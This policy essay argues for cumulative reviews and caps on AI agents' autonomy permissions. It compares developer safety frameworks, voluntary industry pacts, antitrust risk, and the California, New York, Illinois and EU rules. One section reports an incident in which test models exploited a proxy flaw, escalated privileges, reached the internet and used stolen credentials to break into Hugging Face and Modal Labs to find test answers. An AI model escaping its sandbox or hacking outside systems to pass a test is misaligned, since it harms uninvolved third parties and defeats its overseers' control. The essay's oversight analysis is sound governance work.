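| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Keep the cap while the lead lasts |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed | Adopt a cap at least as strict as rivals' once all of them have one |
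| General upleveling | Strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Try to match one rival's cap if doing so costs no more than it cost the rival |

A cap that lasted only as long as the developer's lead might postpone the growth of autonomy without limiting it. Suppose the developer in the illustration has a four-month lead when the cap blocks July's release. The developer holds back July's permission and those that follow until a rival catches up in November. It may then grant all five at once, raising the total from 4.8 points to 8.8. The delay would still be useful if staff spent it testing the safeguards those permissions relied on. But leads at the frontier are usually short, so the developer could not count on having even four months.

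A different weakness of the promise to match competitors with strong safety measures is that one holdout cancels it. If four of five rivals capped their agents' autonomy and the fifth refused, the promise would not require the developer to cap its own. The developer would also need strong evidence about permissions inside other companies, which they mostly keep private. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

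General upleveling requires the least of rivals, because a single competitor can trigger it and it does not depend on how capable the models are. It comes close to making the race to the top a formal policy. If a rival published a list of its agents' permissions and reviewed them against a fixed baseline, Anthropic could probably copy the practice at similar cost and would then have to make a significant effort to do so. A strict cap might not meet the cost condition. A company whose agents lead a quarter of its research would lose more from a cap than one that still relies mainly on people, so it could fairly argue that matching a rival's cap would cost it more.

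The new policy differs most from the old one when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Under the old approach, an autonomy cap would stay in force until the developer could show that a rival was behaving recklessly, whereas under the new one it would take effect only once the developer could show that its rivals were being careful. Because evidence about rivals is scarce, whether the cap applied would probably depend more often on the starting point than on what rivals did.

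Karnofsky himself expects only modest effects from Appendix A, which he regards mainly as a statement of intent. He denies that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all held back. A company that is behind may prefer a race because it hopes to overtake the others while they hesitate. If even one important developer thinks this way, promises that bind only if everyone joins may never take effect, which is a reason to doubt contingent caps as well as unilateral ones.

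### Did the old promise bind anyone?

Critics of version 3.0 argue that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when it comes due. In their view, Anthropic's commitment to pause had an unwritten condition, which was that its leaders still thought pausing was wise. If they didn't, they would change the policy. The critics had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that it would stop if those safeguards were inadequate.

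The critics also say that people relied on the promise. Some report that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the RSP bound the company, and that people made career decisions partly because of it. They argue that if Anthropic meant to pause only if others did too, it could have said so plainly from the start. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He replies that the policy always allowed for revision, that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, and that this revision took about a year of hard work, so the company could hardly change the text at will. Such a delay is a real obstacle, but Anthropic's leadership could eventually overcome it.

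Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have been a credible warning in a way that a report of high risk is not. But they had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the exception for rivals already made the pledge conditional.

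In their account, the company had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind its rivals. It could formally keep the promise but invoke the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency in exchange. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow.

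That reply is persuasive about promises a company is sure to break, but Anthropic's later conduct makes it less clear that this was one of them. In April 2026 it clarified in the policy that it might pause even where Appendix A did not require it to. In November it delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down much by itself because of a policy like this. The delay doesn't contradict him, since Anthropic chose it freely and six weeks is far short of the years he had in mind. But it does suggest that the company could have kept a promise of short, defined pauses. Unlike a free choice, a promise also lets rivals plan around it when deciding whether to limit their own agents.

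Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. An autonomy policy could also combine unconditional and conditional promises. The developer would commit unconditionally to the review itself, a fixed baseline, and an explanation of every increase. Only the cap would depend on rivals, and the developer would state in advance what evidence about them would lift it.

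### Clauses on rivals in other frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a rule for the same problem. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

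OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because they require OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival it points to. Anthropic does not have to. When it relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument, it must compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. But Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, whereas OpenAI's minimum can fall with the least careful developer. If a rule for autonomy only required a developer to stay more protective than a rival, the developer could raise a 5-point cap to 9.5 once the rival had reached 9.6. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would have to prevent that, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition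 held.

The clause would not cover most increases in autonomy in any case. It applies to the categories of risk that OpenAI tracks, which include AI self-improvement. The company lists long-range autonomy separately, as a subject for further research with no fixed threshold. OpenAI does reassess a model when a significant change in deployment makes an earlier safety report out of date. A large new permission might qualify, but several small ones might not, because the existing report could still seem reasonable after each one.

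The wording may also have changed. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. Critics of the RSP would see this as another case of a developer rewriting its rules as a model reaches them, but OpenAI had said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical.

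Google DeepMind relies more openly on judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) described a process in which it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level, assesses the model's risks as a whole and decides explicitly whether they are acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked" capability levels in some fields. Rivals' behaviour could affect the decision about which risks are acceptable. If assessors counted only the risk that their own company added, a careless competitor would make almost any new permission easier to approve, and the company would have no formal change of policy to announce.

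## The case for a voluntary agreement among developers

When every developer's promise depends on what its rivals do, all of them may end up waiting. An agreement would end the wait by having developers start their reviews on the same date, count autonomy in the same unit and accept the same cap, so no signatory would lose customers to another by keeping its word. Developers could also act sooner than a legislature, and change the terms as they learned which permissions caused trouble.

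In 2026, developers and their staff took four steps towards some kind of agreement. All four concerned the pace of AI development or safety controls in general, so their implications for autonomy reviews can only be inferred.

| Step (2026) | Who joined | What they promised | What triggers action | Who enforces it | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a coordinated pause, June 4 | Anthropic alone | Support for a pause, on one condition | Several frontier developers, in several countries, agree to stop on the same terms | Nobody yet | None, since nobody had agreed to anything |
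| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 28 | More than 1,100 employees, but not their companies | Nothing; they made a request to the US government | No trigger | Nobody | Nothing to breach |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 29 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, with President Trump | Four layers of controls and audits, and regular meetings on standards | Training or deploying a frontier model | Each company's own staff, auditor and board | Embarrassment, but no new legal penalty |
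| Shared limits on capability, November 30 | OpenAI alone | A proposal that developers stay below common limits | A model reaches a limit | Not stated | Not stated |

### Anthropic's condition

In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, in the same essay that disclosed how much of its code Claude writes. Axios describes it as the first frontier developer to do so explicitly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company favoured a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier", in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions.

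Similarly, treaties often take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that the first to sign isn't the only one bound. But "multiple" doesn't specify a number, so Anthropic could decide for itself whether enough rivals had joined. An agreement on autonomy caps could specify one, for example by having the cap take effect once four of the six largest developers have signed.

Observers questioned Anthropic's motives. Nolan noted that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before, at a valuation of $965 billion, and that some wondered whether the warning was partly meant to stir up interest. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it wanted rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this accusation. It had also dropped its own implied promise to pause four months earlier. A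 company risks little by offering to pause on a condition it does not expect to be met, and Nolan thought the leading developers were unlikely to reach an agreement. The call was therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do, although its decision in November to delay a training run without any agreement makes the offer easier to believe.

### The July break-in and the employees' statement

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the incident that had led to its first pause in training. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in a cache proxy, a server that stores copies of files for other machines. They then gained higher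 privileges and reached a computer with internet access. They concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test.

The models then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own test. Axios reported that the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

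Neither victim had any say in what OpenAI let its agents do or how well it isolated them, which is a good argument for an agreement. Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to them, rather than dismiss it as one company's failure.

A week after the disclosure, AI workers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The break-in had alarmed many people in the industry, but the statement does not mention it. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that developers may be close to automating AI research, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that work. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 the next. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

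Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. The statement contains no request to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with the support of a third party, and did not want a pause.

They agreed on little beyond that. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, came closest to arguing for a voluntary agreement. He wanted developers to start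 designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

Schulman also valued the statement for creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. A developer may privately want a cap but say nothing because it assumes its rivals would refuse. After July, each company knew that senior people at the others shared at least some of its worries. That makes an agreement easier to propose, but employees cannot commit their employers to one.

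### Proposals from company leaders in September

Companies began making their own proposals in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards immediately, "with or without government support". He wanted to start with monitoring models' behaviour, and said that developers also needed shared standards for when to slow or stop. He also wanted mandatory federal rules, which these standards would supplement.

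Three days later, Amodei published his plan for pacing. In the first step, Anthropic alone promised embedded evaluators. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. In the third, governments, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

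An agreement on autonomy reviews would belong to Amodei's second step, because a common review format is a safety standard. A shared cap on autonomy, however, would limit progress, at least for developers whose agents do much of their research.

### The White House Accord

The leaders of six companies signed the accord with Trump on September 29. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and asks each to set up four layers of controls and audits. The accord doesn't mention accumulated permissions in any of these layers, but companies could do part of a review in each.

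| Layer | What the accord asks for | What it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | A list of every permission in force, each with an expiry date |
| Internal checking team | Ensure that controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems | A check that expired permissions have really stopped working |
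| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | A comparison between today's permissions and those at the baseline date |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | A decision on any grant that would exceed the cap |

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings may be the most useful part of the accord for autonomy reviews, because the companies could use them to choose a baseline date and a unit for counting autonomy.

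A developer could currently satisfy all four layers without reviewing its total, because the layers test only whether controls work as intended. In the earlier illustration, the developer intended to grant all twelve permissions, so its auditor could find every control in order while the added risk stood at 9.6 points. To close this gap, the signatories would have to ask the auditor or the board committee to also judge whether the total since the baseline date is acceptable.

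The developers would also have to choose the starting date carefully, because measuring from the day they signed the accord would preserve the lead of the company that had already delegated most. Suppose one developer has granted nine permissions worth 0.8 points each, or 7.2 points, and another has granted three, or 2.4 points. If the accord counts both from zero and lets each add at most 5 points, each can grant six more permissions, so the first can reach 12 points and the second only 7.2.

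Alternatively, developers could measure autonomy from a state in which people approved every action, and cap the total at 5 points. The first developer would then have to withdraw three permissions, while the second could add three. This is better for safety, but it gives the first developer a reason to refuse. The companies could agree on a date for re-baselining much more easily than on a cap, since a review from the earlier state wouldn't require anyone to withdraw permissions.

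The accord has no limits like those in Amodei's second step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the signatories committed to them whether or not that happens.

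Even so, it goes further than the two earlier steps because company leaders signed it and it assigns duties to particular people inside each company. A developer that wanted to add autonomy reviews would not have to create the auditor or the board committee.

### OpenAI's shared limits

Unlike the accord, OpenAI's November proposal includes a point at which developers must stop. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, outlined it first. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he asked for an industry standard that would specify a first limit on development and what, concretely, developers would have to achieve before going beyond it. One such achievement might be a replacement for today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

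Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the idea company policy on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin summarises their two principles, limits on how capable AI may become relative to people can loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a developer must show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It doesn't say where that limit should be.

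An autonomy cap could work in the same way. Developers would agree on a cap of 5 points and on the evidence that would justify raising it to 6, such as a year in which automatic shutdown of agents worked in every test the company ran. A developer could then plan for the increase and would have a commercial reason to improve its safeguards. The signatories would need to compare every increase with the original figure, as a company that sets its own cap would.

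OpenAI's limits would apply to what models can do, while an autonomy cap applies to what a company lets them do. A company can revoke a permission in an afternoon, but it can't easily make a finished model less capable, so a limit on capability has to work before training ends. In this respect, an autonomy cap would be easier for developers to try first, and to abandon if it turned out badly.

### An alarm that reaches every developer

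None of the steps taken in 2026 would oblige one developer to respond when another has an accident, but an older proposal would. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the others, which pause their own related work. Developers then analyse the danger, add precautions, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

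Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree collectively to pause, hire the same auditor to test all their models, or obey a law that requires the tests and pauses.

A similar rule for autonomy would suspend a permission across the industry after a serious accident at one company. If such a rule had existed in July, OpenAI would have told the other signatories that models had escaped through a proxy in a test environment. Each would have withdrawn its own agents' permission to run similar tests until it had checked that its test environments were isolated. The disruption would have been small, because the rule would have affected one type of permission for perhaps a few weeks. The rule might also have been useful, since Mascellino reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed comparable incidents, though some of those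 may have happened before OpenAI could have warned anyone.

Developers would need to define a serious accident in advance. If the definition were too loose, a rival could stop everyone's work by reporting a trivial fault, and if it were too strict, companies would classify their accidents as minor.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as a particular obstacle, and by September 2026 it had become a practical one. US law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn a few types, known as naked restraints, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output that serve no legitimate joint purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by examining the actual effects on competition.

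A common safety test would probably get the more lenient treatment, because each developer would still decide for itself what to release and when. An agreement to delay or withdraw products takes that decision away. Customers receive less than competition would have given them, as they do when a cartel cuts production to raise prices. The developers may have a far better motive than a cartel, but that alone doesn't make an agreement lawful.

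By this reasoning, an agreement on re-baselining should carry little legal risk, because each company could still keep every permission it reviewed. The signatories would have to avoid telling one another about unreleased features, but they could give the details to an outside body that published only totals. The legal risk of a sunset depends on its wording. If companies agree that every permission needs a fresh decision after six months, each still makes its own decision. An agreement not to renew certain permissions would restrict what they offer, and a cap would do so directly.

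Of the three, a cap is the one a developer most needs its rivals to join. It is also the hardest for competitors to agree on lawfully, which is a problem for anyone who wants an agreement.

Developers that agree to slow down do risk a lawsuit. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, making paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). According to the complaint, most of the coordination happened on September 12, when the heads of three companies publicly agreed with the essay Amodei published that day. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements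 (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Approving an essay is very different from signing a promise to delay a product, and the court may well agree. But the complaint shows how a commitment that depends on what competitors do could cause trouble. A developer that announces "we will cap our agents if you cap yours" has made something like an offer, and a rival that replies in public may seem to have accepted it. A unilateral promise is safer. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies deciding individually to slow down, only to an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

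### Possible remedies

Company leaders disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. Both could be right, because Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which companies can partly do through shared tests, while Amodei's plan includes limits on progress.

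An antitrust exemption passed by Congress would give developers the most protection if it covered private lawsuits, but it looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

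Antitrust experts are also wary. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against harm to competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. That expert preferred guidance to an exemption partly because guidance is easier for agencies to amend as the technology changes.

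The Department of Justice could provide guidance in a business review letter, in which it tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Developers could submit a draft agreement on autonomy reviews and learn whether the department intended to challenge the cap before they adopted it. However, the letter would not stop customers from suing, so it would offer limited reassurance to companies that four subscribers have already sued. Trump's signature on the accord does not solve the problem either, because a voluntary pact cannot change the law.

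Developers could also set up a standards body, which one of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts thought might address safety concerns within existing law. The body would include people from outside the companies and publish a definition of an autonomy increment, a unit for counting increments and a method for re-baselining. Each developer would decide whether to adopt them. The body could also recommend a cap. The legal risk would rise again if members promised one another to follow the recommendation, or if a few large companies wrote the standard to suit themselves.

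Developers could also do without an agreement if a university, nonprofit or government agency published a model rule for autonomy reviews and each company adopted it separately, for its own reasons. This is close to what the plaintiffs say they accept. It gives up some of the advantages of an agreement, because a company could drop the rule the next day without breaking a promise, and its rivals would know that. That loss matters a great deal for a cap but hardly at all for re-baselining.

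### Developers outside the agreement

Any voluntary pact leaves some companies out. The six companies that signed the accord are all American, and they do not include Thinking Machines, whose chief scientist signed the July statement. A developer that stays outside can keep widening its agents' permissions and sell to customers who dislike the signatories' limits. China is the usual example, and Axios reported that US developers and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let it take the lead in frontier AI. They also worry that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up. An agreement about developers' own agents would not bind the people who download such a model, because they decide what it may do.

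Supporters of coordination answer that the agreement should grow to include other countries. Anthropic's condition in June already required developers in several countries to take part. Some experts told Nolan that a deal with China could resemble nuclear arms control, with each side accepting limits and able to verify the other's compliance. Lehane argues that standards must eventually extend beyond national borders, but that the United States needs credible ones at home before it can lead. A national agreement could become international in this way, but this would give its signatories little protection in the meantime.

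A partial agreement may still be worth having. In an invented example, six developers each add 9.6 points of risk, for a total of 57.6. If five of them keep to a cap that holds them at 4.8 each and the sixth refuses, the total falls to 33.6. To cancel that reduction, the sixth would have to raise its own risk to 33.6, three and a half times its starting level. However, one reckless company could matter more than simple addition suggests, and the five signatories would lose customers to the sixth.

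The objection is therefore weak against an agreement to re-baseline and much stronger against one that strictly caps research agents. Developers could begin with permissions whose misuse would mainly hurt outsiders, such as internet access during security tests, where a cap would slow them only slightly. They could also let any developer join on the same terms, which would make it harder to argue that the agreement exists to keep newcomers out.

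## The case for requiring reviews by law

A legislature could impose the autonomy cap that competing developers cannot safely agree on. Each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals, which should remove most of the antitrust risk. The law would also bind developers that refused to join an agreement. A developer that adopts a cap alone can lose customers to competitors that sell the features its cap blocks. If every company had the same cap, that developer would still have to give up those features, but it would be much less likely to lose customers as a result.

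A law would also bind companies that have no interest in caution. Amodei writes that even if Anthropic and most other frontier developers operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. This second argument applies even to re-baselining, because a careless developer may never do it, however little effort it takes.

### Amodei's principles and Karpf's objection

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five principles for US legislation in Amodei's November essay. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as loss of control, and the government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment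 through a defined administrative process. All frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators. The fourth principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build later ones. The fifth would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei had asked for less in June. He wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for four kinds of risk, including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

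None of the five principles amounts to a cumulative autonomy review. The risk assessment is due when a company trains or deploys a new model, so a developer that kept one model for a year and granted it twelve permissions might have to complete only one assessment, before granting the first. Embedded evaluators would be more likely to notice the accumulated permissions because they would be present all year. The fifth principle comes closest to a cap, but like OpenAI's proposed limits, it would apply to capabilities, not permissions.

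Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry design its own limits at all. Amodei's September essay had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens heavy fines. Without such enforcement, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way.

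Amodei answers part of this in the November essay, where he now says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Karpf's complaint about self-interest is harder to dismiss, because Amodei would require rivals to accept embedded evaluators and perhaps a waiting period, both of which Anthropic has already adopted. However, a speed limit on AI-led research or a strict autonomy cap would hold Anthropic back more than rivals that delegate less to AI, so its position on a cap would be a fair test of Karpf's suspicion.

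### What existing laws require

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Such incidents include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the law already treats autonomy as a source of danger.

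A large developer must reassess its position on three occasions, and each leaves a gap:

- It reviews its framework at least once a year, but this is a review of its methods and need not cover the permissions it has granted.
- It publishes a transparency report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. "Deploy" means making a model available to outsiders, so letting an internal agent merge code doesn't count.
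- It sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This could reveal the effect of accumulated permissions, but the law sets no fixed starting point and doesn't require a list of them.

Under SB 53, a developer deciding whether a model exceeds 10²⁶ operations must add the computing power used for fine-tuning and other material modifications to that used for the original training. A company that trained a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and later used another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to modify it would be covered, although neither step exceeds the threshold alone. Small changes in permissions can add up in the same way, but the law has no equivalent rule for them.

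Under California law, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A developer could therefore give a unilateral commitment some legal force without new legislation by writing an annual cumulative autonomy review into its framework, because California could then fine it for skipping the review. The developer could still remove the promise later, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

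The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same thresholds. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. However, a developer needs the regulator's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The limits were $10 million and $30 million before legislators amended the act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

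New York's act also has a provision similar to a sunset clause, but it applies only to a company's registration. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The statement's listed contents are the developer's owners, addresses and contacts, so a developer could keep renewing it on time while its agents' permissions grew.

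Illinois went furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same thresholds and requires developers to renew their disclosure statements every year. From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must also hire an independent auditor annually. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

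The auditor must determine whether the developer has complied with the act and with its own framework. Neither has to set a limit on autonomy, so a company could pass every audit while the total autonomy of its AI systems kept rising.

### How the EU code differs

The European Union's AI Act is binding. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the Act. Developers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission's power to demand information, gain access to models or recall them began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

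The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers providers of models with "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Even so, the drafters assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement published by the Future of Life Institute.

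Signatories must assess their safety framework at least once a year. They must also update their report on a model if something materially undermines the case for its safety, such as the model gaining new tools. For their most capable models, they must give the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. One is when the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" haven't changed since the last report. Affordances include access to tools and the level of human oversight, so a new permission can count as a change.

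Of the four, this comes closest to counting small changes together. Several permissions, each too minor to prompt an update, could still be reviewed together within six months. But the developer would compare its model with the previous report, not with a fixed baseline, so the reports could miss the total change over a year, just as Anthropic's Risk Reports could. The act also targets models on the EU market, so the report might not cover a permission that a company granted only to its internal research agents.

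The code contains another comparison that could help or hinder a cumulative review. Signatories normally need outside evaluators, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Developers who always compare new models with the same fully assessed one are re-baselining, but if each exempted model could serve as the standard for the next, small differences could build up unnoticed.

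| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Regular reassessment | Framework yearly; internal-use summaries normally every three months | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Framework yearly; reports on top models every six months, with exceptions |
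| Small changes counted together | Only computing power | Only computing power | Only computing power | Partly, since the last report |
| Cap on autonomy | No | No | No | No |
| Expiry date | None | Company's registration, after two years | Company's registration, after one year | None for permissions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

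The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer that just reaches the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a cap that delayed an important product could easily cost more. A developer willing to break a cap might simply pay the fine, unless each unauthorised permission counted as a separate violation or the regulator could order the company to withdraw the permission.

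None of the four caps autonomy or sets an expiry date for permissions, the measures that are hardest for a developer to adopt alone.

### The smallest amendment

Illinois would be the easiest state in which to add a cumulative review, because it already requires an audit. Legislators could add two sentences to Section 10 of SB 315, which contains the framework and audit duties. For example:

> At least once a year, a large frontier developer shall assess together all permissions in force, regardless of when they were granted, that let its frontier models act without human approval, including in internal use. It shall send the Agency a summary stating whether it would approve them all if they were proposed as a single change.

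The words "whenever granted" make the baseline a state in which people approved every action, so no company could reset its total by counting only from the day the amendment passed. The reference to internal use covers the research agents that the definition of "deploy" leaves out. The annual auditor already checks compliance with all of Section 10, and the act already penalizes failure to transmit a required document, so neither provision would need to change.

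Legislators would have to put these sentences among the act's direct duties. If they only added autonomy reviews to the list of topics a framework must describe, a developer could comply by describing a very weak review. Legislators would also need to define "permission", or one company might list "write software" as a single permission while another listed 400.

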